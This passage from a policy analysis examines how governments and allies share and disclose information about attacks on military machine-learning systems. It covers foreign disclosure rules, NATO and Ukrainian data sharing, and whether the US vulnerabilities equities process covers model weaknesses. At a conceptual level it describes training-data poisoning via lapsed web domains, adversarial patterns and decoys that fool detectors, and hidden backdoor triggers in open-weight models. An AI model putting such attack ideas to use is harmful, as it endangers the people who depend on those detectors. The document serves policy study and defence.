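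The plan also calls for a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Industries such as finance already have these centers. Banks, for example, use theirs to warn each other about attacks and exchange information with the government. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. The plan assigns the job to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gives the Defense Department no role.

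Nick Andersen, who runs CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that there was no timeline for the centre. A draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among the agencies, and officials were still considering several options. He said they wanted to get it right so that the industry wouldn't later create a parallel group. CISA was also trying to rebuild its depleted staff and replacing the legal framework under which agencies and infrastructure companies had held joint discussions since 2006.

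As Andersen and Cybersecurity Dive describe it, the centre would mainly collect threat information from AI companies, brief the government on it and help agencies warn other businesses. That is useful for phishing or malware, but information about battlefield deception has to go from a military unit to companies, and nothing made public about the centre provides for that. The Defense Department could join and contribute tearlines, but whether it would depends on the same reviewers and classification guides as before.

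*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. They ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among measures to secure AI, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for value for money. The paper also proposes that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. It discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from parts of the agenda, although that concern applies more to its proposals on auditing and testing. The interests of such a panel also lean towards frontier laboratories. Under the proposed scheme, cleared staff at a few large companies could receive classified briefings while the small firm that builds a drone's detector heard nothing, and a classified briefing can't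 go into a public catalog in any case.

### NSA guidance without cases

The NSA is the American agency best placed to do what CERT-UA did and publish an official account that MITRE could cite. In September 2023 it announced an AI Security Center to protect AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The centre has since published unclassified guidance with other American and allied agencies, including April 2024 advice on deploying AI systems securely.

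Its May 2025 guidance on protecting AI data comes closest to the attacks in this field. It covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberately poisoned data, and the gradual drift of real-world data away from the training set. One poisoning method it explains is buying lapsed web addresses, which is also the subject of an ATLAS case study. It advises dataset compilers to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each item so that developers can detect files that have changed since.

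This advice is sound. Because it rests on published research, it reached the public without any argument over sources or error rates, but it also adds nothing to the record of what enemies do. The NSA may have chosen the topic because it had seen such an attack or because the academic work was convincing, and the text doesn't show which. A company can use the guidance to guard its training data against lapsed web addresses, but it can't learn from it whether any armed force has ever tried to poison a military model.

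## Sharing classified reports with allies

An ally's army may be the next to encounter the plywood launchers. The United States can give the ally all or part of the report without declassifying any of it, so the ally doesn't need a public catalog entry. A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to the report. A British officer cleared for Secret, for example, has no right to an American Secret report until an American official with the proper authority decides to disclose it to Britain.

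### Who may release a report

The National Disclosure Policy sets the highest classification level that officials may disclose to each country for each kind of military information. Its text is not public, but its main conditions appear in a Department of Defense directive, *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) still lists the directive among the governing rules but also cites later orders, so some details may have changed since 1992.

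An official may disclose classified military information only if all of these are true:

1. Disclosure fits American foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. It fits American military objectives, and a leak would not create an unreasonable risk.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
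5. The official discloses only what the purpose requires.

A warning about decoys seems to benefit the ally more than the United States, but officials may count the ally's greater military strength, or information it gives in return, as an American gain. Limiting disclosure to what the purpose requires is a bigger problem for engineers. If officials decide that the purpose is to warn pilots, they have no reason to include the error rates or the software version.

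Foreign disclosure officers make most of these decisions. Each has a letter setting out what they may release, to whom and at what level, and can release only information their own organisation produced. If the drone belongs to the Army, an Army officer can clear facts about its detector but not the intercepted call, which belongs to the agency that collected it.

The policy also sorts military information into eight categories, and the plywood report falls into at least three. The enemy's use of decoys counts as military intelligence, and the detector's errors count as information about equipment in service. A retrained detector still in testing counts as research and development until the force adopts it, so with monthly retraining the newest detector would change category every few weeks. A country may be eligible for Secret information in one category and only Confidential in another,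 so the officer may have to divide a two-page report.

When a disclosure would exceed what the policy allows, the request goes to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the intelligence agencies, the armed services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In wartime, the Department of Defense directive lets the head of a major command give information up to Top Secret to an allied force that is taking part in the fighting, if combined operations require it, and report the disclosure afterwards. A British squadron flying beside the American unit could learn about the plywood the same night, but this exception would not cover an ally fighting the same enemy elsewhere.

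The best recent evidence on speed comes from GAO's interviews with officials who handle requests to buy equipment. One official estimated that over 70 per cent of cases continue existing sales and so pass under established policy. Working out whether a precedent exists can take from a few days to a year. Officials estimated that under 10 per cent of requests are delayed at that stage, usually because the technology is new. GAO did not validate these estimates. A warning is simpler to send than equipment, but an early report on a learned detector's errors may have no precedent to follow.

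Staff shortages and turnover add to the delay. Six of the ten organisations the Defense Department surveyed for a 2024 report said they had missed review deadlines, and the Navy estimated it was 126 people short. Some disclosure officers in the field rotate out just as they become proficient.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), a provision of the annual defence act, gave the secretary of defense 180 days from 18 December 2025 to recommend how to update the disclosure policy for technologies that include AI and autonomous systems. Revisions to the policy may follow up to a year later. The provision deals mainly with transfers of equipment and does not mention reports of attacks on that equipment.

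### Markings, agreements and the third-country rule

Release markings show how officials have decided a report may be shared. NOFORN means that no foreign national may see it. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, names the governments that may receive it. ORCON, short for originator control, means that a reader needs permission from the agency that produced the information before passing it on, even to another American agency. An analyst who marks a page NOFORN out of habit keeps it from every ally, and an ally cannot ask for a change unless it knows the page exists.

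The recipient government also has to accept conditions, usually in a general security agreement that covers everything the two countries exchange. It promises to protect the information, use it only for the agreed purpose, give it only to cleared people who need it, and report any leak. It also promises not to reveal the information to a third country, organisation or person without written American permission. The Department of Defense directive extends this promise to "acknowledgment of its possession", so without that permission Britain could not submit an American report on plywood launchers to MITRE, or even tell Poland that it had the report.

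This rule can also affect what an ally says about its own experience. Suppose a British unit had noticed the plywood a month before the American report arrived. Britain is free to publish its own observation, but a reader in Washington may suspect a leak, and British officials would need records showing what they already knew. A cautious official may decide that publishing isn't worth the dispute.

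Reports that combine several countries' information are even harder to share, because American rules require every contributor to agree before disclosure. If five governments each approve 80% of requests and decide independently, all five will approve about a third of requests.

### One report, four audiences

Suppose some allies use the Army's drone and others don't, and an American agency intercepted the call. The outcomes below are informed guesses, as are the markings on the original report.

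| Audience | Who decides | What officials probably remove |
|---|---|---|
| American staff only | The officer who writes the report, following the classification guides | Nothing, though the call goes into a separate addendum |
| Five Eyes | The Army's disclosure officer; the intercepting agency for the call; the manufacturer for its own data | Training data; error rates, for a partner that doesn't fly the drone |
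| NATO | The Army's disclosure officer, or the committee if policy does not cover the release | The call, error rates, software version and fix |
| Ukraine | The Army's disclosure officer if an existing policy covers Ukraine, otherwise the committee | The call and fix; error rates, unless Ukraine flies the drone |

The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose partnership grew out of sharing signals intelligence after the Second World War. The intercepted call may therefore reach Australia more easily than the detector's error rate, which is information about an American weapon. A partner that flies the drone has a strong claim to the breakdown by light, since its pilots face the same problem at dusk. A partner that is only considering buying the drone has a weaker claim, and the Department of Defense directive requires officials to withhold a system's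 vulnerabilities to countermeasures until a sale is complete, so the buyer would officially learn about the plywood problem only after the purchase.

A report shared with NATO can reach all 32 member countries, so officials have to consider the least secure of them. Once NATO accepts the report, staff give it one of the alliance's own markings, which are, from lowest to highest, NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET. The United States has no level that matches NATO RESTRICTED. Members protect the report under common NATO rules, and registries control the more sensitive copies. The United States remains the originator, and NATO needs its consent to lower the marking or send the report outside the alliance.

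Declassifying the text would still not make it public. NATO's policy on its unclassified information (NATO, 2002) requires a release review even for documents marked NATO UNCLASSIFIED. Information that has passed the review carries no marking. A harmless, unclassified sentence could therefore be in the hands of 32 governments while MITRE still had no right to publish it.

Sharing within an alliance can improve quickly when troops are fighting together. At the start of the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, national need-to-know rules and incompatible systems held back intelligence sharing, according to Finabel (2026), a European organisation that promotes cooperation between armies. In 2010 NATO set up a common classified network, which eventually let 48 contributing countries exchange information, though each country still chose what to share.

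Ukraine belongs to neither group and has the most immediate use for the report. The commander's shortcut probably does not apply, because American forces aren't fighting beside Ukrainian ones, but urgency can also speed up reviews. GAO reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, some reviews for Ukraine that would normally have taken a year took weeks, and others took hours, though this required overtime and delayed other work. Policy can also stop sharing, as it did in March 2025, when the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week.

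If the enemy is Russia, the fact that officials would release most readily would be the least useful to Ukraine, because Ukrainian crews have probably seen more Russian decoys than any American has. They would gain more from the breakdown by lighting conditions and the software version, if they fly the same drone.

### When the observation belongs to an ally

The same rules apply when the United States receives a report from an ally. If a Dutch drone struck plywood decoy launchers and the Dutch government told the United States in confidence, the Department of Defense directive would bar American officials from passing the information on without written Dutch consent. The annual list of deceptions that would give MITRE an official source could include the case only with that consent.

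Foreign information also has its own handling rules. The federal rules on eCFR refer staff to a separate instruction for NATO classified information. They generally require staff to protect other governments' information as if it were American, unless a treaty or agreement requires otherwise. An analyst who adds a paragraph of Dutch information to an American report therefore adds a second set of conditions to the document.

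The leaked Ukrainian assessments of jammed weapons included hit rates that Ukraine had observed for American weapons. If Ukraine supplied these figures in confidence, the Defense Department could not properly have published them without permission, however much they interested American taxpayers or the manufacturers' competitors.

A simpler way for an ally to get its observation into a public catalog is to publish it. CERT-UA published a report on the LAMEHUG malware, which MITRE cited, and no American official had to approve either step.

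### NATO's exploratory team and the AUKUS trials

Two exploratory NATO research teams led by MITRE began work in Paris in March 2023, backed by more than 10 countries and NATO bodies. One studied how to speed up the adoption of AI. The other, which Christina Liaghati of MITRE helped lead, studied threats to AI systems and their vulnerabilities. According to DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, both teams were under the alliance's Information Systems Technology panel, and NATO would use their findings in its next AI strategy update.

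An exploratory team in NATO's research organisation normally runs for about a year and considers whether a longer project is worthwhile. In a summary of its revised AI strategy published in July 2024, NATO calls for a shared approach to testing AI across the alliance but describes no attack on an allied model. The threat team does not appear to have published a collection of incidents either. Any such collection may be classified, but exploratory work doesn't need one, since members can discuss published attacks and compare test methods without disclosing what happened to their own drones.

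Australia, Britain and the United States have gone further in sharing models under their AUKUS pact. In April 2023 they flew and drove AI-equipped vehicles together at Upavon in southern England, exchanging models and retraining them during the flights. In a later trial in South Australia, scientists attacked robotic vehicles with jamming, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. These trials produce the evidence an ally wants, because the attackers and defenders are on the same side and can compare records afterwards. The public accounts describe the exercises but not the results.

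Both kinds of cooperation avoid the hardest disclosure problem, which is how to share observations from combat that begin as one country's secret. Three governments running a trial together can agree in advance who may see the data. But their own scientists devise the attacks used in the trial, so they may miss what an enemy will try next.

### Ukraine's battlefield images

Ukraine shares combat data on a far larger scale. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has called the country's wartime data one of its "cards" in negotiations (Reuters, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*, The Straits Times). In January 2026 he promised a system in which allies could train their models. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a separate secure environment that was being built for Ukrainian companies with the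 American software firm Palantir. By 12 March a platform for allies existed, and Fedorov said it would let them train models without giving away sensitive data (*Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, The Straits Times).

Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs, the platform behind this work, through an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors supply the data, and Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on it help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The ministry did not say how it counted the targets, so the figure can't be used as a detection rate.

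In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the platform holds more than 5 million annotated frames. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays releasing the data to protect troops who are still fighting. The companies work inside a secure area and can't download the dataset. Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had not previously let a foreign country use the machine-learning system built around that data.

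The published descriptions list what the frames show, such as tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed drones. They don't mention decoys, camouflage that fooled a model, or any record of a model's mistakes. The platform may still contain such material, but its stated purpose is training.

Training images can still help an ally's models resist deception. If an annotator has labelled a striped KamAZ as a truck, a British model trained on that frame becomes a little harder to fool with stripes, and nobody has to disclose that the stripes ever worked. Humphreys thought a developer would need thousands of such images. Two thousand would be only one frame in 2,500 of the Ukrainian set, though many would be near-copies from the same video. A company could also test its own model on frames kept out of training to see which types of vehicle it misses. The company would then learn about its own weaknesses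 while Ukraine's stayed private.

Sharing works only if the labels are right. The more allies use the platform, the more of them a mislabelled decoy can affect. A company with no copy of the data would find it hard to trace a bad label months later. The delay also matters, because Russian units may change their camouflage within weeks, but its length does not appear to be public.

A record of a deception would have to include the frame, the model's output at the time, the model's version, and what the object turned out to be. Ukraine has reasons to withhold these details even from allies. They show where its drones fail, and Fedorov regards the data as something to bargain with.

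### How allies share radar signals

Allies have been sharing what they know about an enemy for much longer in electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals. A radar warning receiver in an aircraft measures incoming pulses and compares them with a library of known radars. If it finds a match, it shows the pilot what kind of radar it has detected. When an enemy fields a new radar or changes an old one, specialists add the new values to the library and load the updated library into the receivers, a process called reprogramming.

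The NATO Emitter Database lets allies read, review and update shared records of radars and other transmitters. It is more than 25 years old and is NATO's main platform for exchanging these records, according to *Future Command and Control of Electronic Warfare* by JAPCC, a military research centre that works with NATO. Delegates from 21 countries attended one of its twice-yearly meetings in September 2025 (Daniel 2025, *Canada hosts first post-pandemic NATO Electronic Warfare Advisory Group meeting*).

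Standard fields help make this possible. A pulse has a frequency, a width and a repetition rate, so Greek and Canadian measurements can go in the same columns. NATO members have also agreed on a common format for exchanging records of which transmitters an enemy has and where they are. A naval commander quoted in Armada International's *The Need for Synergy* called the format an important step towards solving the alliance's data-sharing problems.

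The signal can also be measured in a way that does not depend on the receiver, and physics limits how freely an enemy can change it. A radar that sends 2,000 pulses a second waits 500 microseconds between them, enough time for an echo to return from 75 kilometres away. If it sends pulses faster to hide its identity, it needs extra processing to measure distances that far. Modern radars vary their signals more than older ones did, but their purpose still limits how much they can vary them.

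Every record also has a known user. Daniel notes that Canada's electronic warfare centre turns such information into mission data that goes directly into the systems of the country's navy, air force and army. Each country keeps control of its own equipment. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) told industry that a planned electronic warfare system would support "national reprogramming" and the exchange of mission data. An ally can contribute a radar's pulse rate without revealing how well its own jammer works against that radar.

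These conditions hold only in part for attacks on models:

| Condition | Radar signals | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fields | Frequency, pulse width, repetition rate | ATLAS names the techniques; no agreed fields for a decoy's heat, or for distance and light |
| Measurable signals | Same signal for every receiver in range | The decoy is measurable; its effect differs from model to model |
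| A known user | A national centre that updates receivers | The programme office or manufacturer, if either has the right to retrain the model |

The gap in the middle row is the hardest to close. A coating that defeats an American model may not defeat a British one trained on other images, so an ally can't load an American error rate into its own drone as it would load a pulse rate. But it can use pictures of the plywood decoy. A shared record could give the decoy's size, its temperature after an hour in the sun, and labelled images from several heights in visible and infrared light, with the distance and time of day for each. Each country would retrain and test its own model on this data, without having to disclose how often its drones had been fooled. Some images might still reveal details of the sensor that took them, in which case an ally could build a copy of the decoy and photograph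 that.

Ukraine's platform already supplies labelled images to foreign developers. It seems to lack a field for marking objects as decoys and a way for allies to correct labels or add their own images, as members of the Emitter Database can with radar records.

Such a library would probably be classified, so MITRE couldn't use it directly. It would also need faster updates than radar libraries get, because a truck crew can change the stripes on its truck in an afternoon, while a new radar takes years to develop. Sdrakas (2026), in *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture*, writes that emitter libraries are often slow to update and that NATO's difficulty is processing, releasing and using the data quickly enough.

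## Whether the US vulnerabilities process covers machine-learning weaknesses

A military that tests its models on plywood launchers may find weaknesses that no enemy has used yet. Some may be in commercial models that carmakers or border police also use. When US agencies find a flaw like this in ordinary software, they use the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the vendor. "Equities" are the different agencies' interests in the flaw. The Commerce Department may want an American product fixed quickly, while the NSA may want to use the flaw to enter a foreign network.

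The process dates from 2010 and was secret for years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's hacking tools. Technology experts then pressed the government to explain how it handled flaws, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). In November 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published a new charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. In a blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Joyce explained that the government might keep some flaws secret so it could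 use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

The charter does not mention machine learning, so whether it covers a weakness in a model depends on definitions its drafters wrote for software and equipment.

### From submission to decision

Ten agencies sit on the Equities Review Board, which settles disputed cases. They are the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through the Justice Department, and the NSA and Cyber Command through the Defense Department. The board meets monthly, and a White House official directs the process. The NSA, which probably finds the most flaws, also runs the secretariat, which receives and circulates submissions and keeps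 the records. This role gives the NSA no extra vote.

A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency that thinks it has found a qualifying flaw tells the secretariat as soon as practicable. It describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends either disclosure or restriction.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
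4. If the agencies can't settle an objection among themselves, the board decides, by vote if necessary. An agency that loses can take the matter to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If it is to restrict, the board reviews the flaw every year until someone discloses it, it becomes public, or it no longer poses a danger.

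An unopposed disclosure should therefore take about 13 business days. A disputed one has to wait for a board meeting, by which time engineers may have replaced a model they retrain monthly. A yearly review would come about twelve versions later. Retraining does not always remove a weakness, so someone would have to test the current version before the board could know whether the weakness was still there.

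The agencies can also choose a course between full disclosure and secrecy. They can advise users on reducing the danger without describing the flaw, limit their own use of it, tell American and allied agencies at a classified level, or inform the vendor indirectly. If a commercial detector mistook plywood for launchers at dusk, for example, the government could advise every user to have a person check detections in poor light, without mentioning plywood. Foreign disclosure rules would still apply if the government told an ally in secret, and the ally could not pass the information to the vendor without American consent.

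When deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the agencies consider its effect on defence, its value for intelligence and military operations, the interests of American companies, and relations with other countries. The questions about defence include how likely the vendor is to produce a fix and how likely users are to install it. These are harder to answer for models, which CSET notes may be more difficult to patch than ordinary software.

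### Whether the charter has changed since 2017

No revised charter appears to be public. PolicyRisk's 2026 copy of the law on reporting about the process still defines the process by the document dated 15 November 2017. This is fairly weak evidence, because the law dates to December 2019, according to CustomsMobile, and would keep that wording until Congress amended it, even if the White House had since replaced the charter.

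Under the U.S. Code, an intelligence agency that changes how it decides which flaws to submit to the vulnerabilities process must describe the change to the congressional intelligence committees. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the provision doesn't require the committees to publish it. An agency could therefore have decided years ago whether to submit machine-learning weaknesses without the public knowing.

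The White House abolished Joyce's post in 2018, but the charter lets an equivalent official direct the process. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, would have been an obvious place to extend the process to models, but it mentions neither the process nor weaknesses in models. In September, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, were still calling for changes to the process because they expect AI to uncover far more software flaws. Daniel held Joyce's post under President Obama, so he would probably have known of a major revision.

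### The tests for entry

The agency that finds a flaw decides whether it qualifies for the vulnerabilities process, and must check it against a definition, a threshold, and a list of exclusions and exceptions.

The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as "a weakness in an information system or its components" that could be exploited or could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It does not mention machine learning, but that omission alone does not exclude models, because a model running on a drone's computer is a component of an information system on any ordinary reading.

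A vulnerability must also be "newly discovered and not publicly known". "Newly discovered" excludes very little, since it covers anything the government has discovered since the original process took effect on 16 February 2010. A flaw counts as publicly known if its vendor knows about it or information about it is in the public domain.

Agencies do not submit certain problems even if they are new and secret, including poor configuration, "misuse of available device features", misuse of engineering tools, and the discovery that a system has "no inherent security features by design". The exclusions seem to have been written with industrial equipment in mind, since many older factory controllers carry out any command they receive. These controllers are dangerous on an open network, but their makers already know they have no password.

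Agencies also do not have to submit flaws that researchers find in open, unclassified work sponsored by the government, though they must notify the secretariat. This exemption probably keeps a large share of what the government learns about weaknesses in models out of the process, because universities do much of that research and publish it.

Finally, the process has exceptions for "partner agreements and sensitive operations", which are detailed in a classified annex. An agency that uses an exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it to the head of the board. The other agencies receive only totals.

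### Six cases

No ruling on a machine-learning weakness is public, so the outcomes below are interpretations of the charter's text. An agency's lawyers may read it differently.

| Weakness | Does it enter the process? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A memory bug in a model-serving library | Yes, if the maker doesn't know of it | "Newly discovered and not publicly known" |
| The general susceptibility of image classifiers to altered inputs | No | "Publicly known" |
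| A pattern that defeats one commercial detector | Probably, though the opposite reading is respectable | "Weakness"; "publicly known" |
| A hidden trigger in an open-weight model | Yes if an outsider planted it; perhaps not if the developer did | The vendor's awareness, in the definition of "publicly known" |
| A flaw in the US military's own targeting model | Probably not | The vendor's awareness again |
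| A flaw in an adversary's targeting model | On the words, yes; in practice it probably falls under an exception | "Information systems"; "sensitive operations" |

#### A bug in the code around the model

A model-serving library is the software that runs a model and answers requests to it. Suppose an NSA analyst finds that an oversized request to one of these libraries overwrites part of the computer's memory and lets the sender take control. The fault is in the code and the makers can patch it, so it doesn't matter that the program serves a model. MITRE makes the same distinction in its Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of flaw, where a note tells users to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or is a general software weakness that appears in an AI product.

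Google's threat researchers counted 212 flaws disclosed in model-serving software in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). With so many people looking for such flaws, someone else may publish one while the agencies are still considering whether to disclose it, which would leave them no decision to make.

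Nearly a quarter of the 212 came from interfaces that don't check who is using them, or from servers that attackers can trick into sending requests on their behalf. Some of these might fail the test for a different reason. If the makers left out a login because they expected people to run the program only on their own machines, an official could treat it as a system with no security features by design.

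#### A weakness that all image classifiers share

Researchers have written since 2013 about small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Entry 1039 in MITRE's list of weaknesses covers this problem in products that recognise images or sounds but do not properly detect or handle altered inputs. Because any vendor can read about the weakness, it is publicly known and does not enter the US vulnerabilities process.

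Entering this weakness into the vulnerabilities process would achieve little, because no single vendor could act on the disclosure. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating some AI vulnerabilities as structural risks rather than patchable bugs, and this weakness is a good candidate.

#### A pattern that defeats one detector

This case is the hardest and matters most for camouflage. Suppose a government laboratory computes a printed pattern that makes one company's vehicle detector miss trucks, and nobody else has seen the pattern. Whether it enters the vulnerabilities process depends on what counts as the "weakness".

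One possible answer is that the weakness is the general problem that everyone knows about, and the pattern is only a new way to exploit it. On this reading the process does not apply, because the vendor already knows that somebody could build a pattern like this, even if it has never seen this one.

The other answer, and the better one, is that the weakness belongs to this detector. Programmers have understood memory errors for decades, yet a new memory error in a particular program still goes through the process, because the maker doesn't know its product contains one. If familiarity with a type of flaw made every example publicly known, very few software flaws would qualify either. Submitters also have to name the affected products, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of flaws in particular products rather than types of flaw.

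A lawyer could make three other arguments for excluding the pattern, but each has a problem. The first is that the pattern does not damage the "integrity" of information, because the camera records the painted truck accurately and only the label is wrong. However, the definition also covers a weakness that "could be exploited", and this one could be. The second is that showing the detector a painted truck misuses one of its features. This is strained, because the detector is meant to look at trucks. The third, that the detector has no security features by design, is more plausible, since its developers may never have tried to make it resist deception. But that exclusion covers discovering that protection is missing altogether, and a specific pattern that works against a specific product is a much more useful discovery.

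The definition's reference to exploitation also helps separate a weakness from ordinary poor performance. A detector that misses a third of trucks in fog performs poorly, but no attacker is causing the misses. If an enemy can make the detector miss a truck at will by painting the truck, the enemy can exploit that failure.

An agency that has found a way to compute one pattern can usually compute many more. Submitting each one separately would overwhelm the secretariat, and fixing the detector against one might not protect it from the next. It would make more sense to submit the method with a few examples. If the patterns also fool other companies' detectors, there would be several vendors to tell, and the agency may not know who all of them are.

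The equities process covers only vulnerabilities the government knows about. If a university laboratory found the pattern, it could publish it or report it to CISA. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency may make a flaw public as early as 45 days after first trying to contact a vendor that doesn't respond, even if there is no patch. The equities process sets no time limit on keeping a flaw restricted and requires only a yearly review.

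#### A hidden trigger

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the numbers the model learned in training. A hidden trigger is an input, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in an image, that makes an otherwise normal model do something chosen by whoever planted it. If an outsider planted a trigger by corrupting the training data and the developer hasn't noticed, there is a strong case for entering it into the vulnerabilities process, because it can be exploited and nobody has published it.

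The charter works badly if the developer planted the trigger. The vendor is then "aware of its existence", so on a literal reading the flaw is publicly known, even though no user knows about it. The drafters can't have wanted this, since the charter's main aim is to protect the public. They assumed that a vendor who knew about a flaw would fix it. An agency could reasonably set the literal reading aside, or treat the trigger as sabotage and warn the public through other channels without asking the board.

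Even when the trigger enters the process, disclosing it to the vendor may accomplish less than it would for ordinary software. The developer can publish a corrected model but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded and built into other products. An agency would also have to warn those users, but it has no list of them.

#### The US military's own model

If the Defense Department built the detector in the American drone that mistook plywood for missile launchers, it is also the vendor. It would know about any flaw it found in the detector, so the flaw would not meet the threshold for the process. This fits the purpose of the process, which is to decide whether the government should tell someone else about a flaw.

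If a contractor built the detector and its engineers don't know about the flaw, the flaw could qualify under the wording of the equities process. In practice, the programme office can tell the contractor, and no other agency is likely to object. The delay comes earlier, between the unit seeing the plywood and the programme office learning of it, and the equities process does not shorten it.

The charter covers some government-made equipment. Agencies must report flaws in NSA-certified systems and encryption to the NSA, which submits them to the process. A learned detector for launchers does not clearly fall into either category. The White House's June 2026 policy on national security systems, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which would cover the drone's computer, is more likely to apply. It makes agency heads accountable for defending such systems. The director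 of the NSA may also issue emergency directives telling agencies to protect them against threats and vulnerabilities, and the framework extends to contractors who operate them, according to National Law Review (2026). The NSA could in principle order every command using the detector to add a human check at dusk. No public case has tested whether it would regard plywood as a vulnerability in the memorandum's sense.

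The answer changes if the drone's detector is a lightly adapted commercial model. Every other product built on that model may have the same flaw, and the company that made the model may not know about it. As a flaw in that company's product, it resembles the pattern that defeats one commercial detector, and the better reading is that it enters the process. But officials may have classified the fact that the drone uses the model. If so, the submission to the other agencies would have to go over a secure network, and any later warning to the company could not mention the drone.

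#### An adversary's model

The charter's definition isn't limited to American products. Read literally, it covers a flaw in an enemy's targeting model, because the model is part of an information system and the flaw is unpublished and unknown to the model's makers. An American command that discovered that an enemy drone ignores any truck under a tarpaulin would therefore have to submit the flaw to the secretariat, and the agencies would have to consider whether to tell the enemy's arms manufacturer.

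No agency would recommend telling the manufacturer about a weakness in an enemy's weapon, and the military is unlikely to submit such discoveries to the process. The exception for sensitive operations probably covers them, though only someone who has read the classified annex can confirm this. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure is consistent with this view, because the category would not normally include an enemy's weapon.

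Secrecy creates a conflict of interests only if the enemy's model shares its weakness with products that friendly countries use. A cheap drone may run a version of a public detector. If American testers find a pattern that defeats both the enemy's version and the public one, keeping it secret protects American trucks but leaves other users exposed. The agencies on the board exist to weigh such conflicts, but they could do so only if the command treated its discovery as a flaw in a public detector as well as a way to hide from an enemy drone.

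### What the published figures show

The only official annual figure that appears to be public is for fiscal year 2023. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time that year, and the other 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The appendix lists the number known to have been patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure.

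The ten reconsidered flaws, about a quarter of the total, are the best public evidence that the government sometimes releases flaws it previously withheld. They don't show how readily it does so, since the number it reviewed and kept is secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that, for the process as a whole, the government revealed how many flaws it disclosed but not how many it kept to exploit. The NSA's figure of 91 per cent does not fill this gap, because it covers one agency in an earlier period, and the remaining 9 per cent included flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them.

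The U.S. Code requires a yearly classified report to the intelligence committees with the number of flaws submitted, the number disclosed to each vendor, and the number, by category, that agencies kept out of the process under its exceptions. The public appendix needs to include only the total number disclosed and the total known to be patched. No appendix for a year after 2023 appears to be public, although the director of national intelligence is allowed to skip the report if Congress has already received an equivalent one.

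Thirty-nine is only a total, so we can't tell from it whether any of the flaws was in a model. The disclosures the NSA has acknowledged by name are about ordinary software, such as a fault in how Windows checked digital certificates, which the agency reported to Microsoft in January 2020. There is no public sign that a weakness in what a model has learned has ever gone through the process. This absence is only weak evidence that none has, because a vendor warned privately about its detector would have little reason to announce it.

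The secret figures may not settle the question either. The law requires a count of the flaws that agencies submitted and those they left out under the exceptions, but not of discoveries they never regarded as vulnerabilities. If a command treated a printed pattern as camouflage, or a laboratory treated it as a finding about accuracy, neither would file anything, and the committees would not see from the figures that anything was missing.

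Public databases are of little help in checking whether a machine-learning weakness is already known. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) describes the main one, the CVE list, as entries that each have an identification number, a description and at least one public reference. The list works well for a bug in a named version of a program. Google's researchers tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Help Net Security, but the examples given are flaws in the programs around models. An official who searched the list for a pattern that defeats a particular detector would probably find nothing, even if the vendor had known about it for months.

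### The exceptions and their critics

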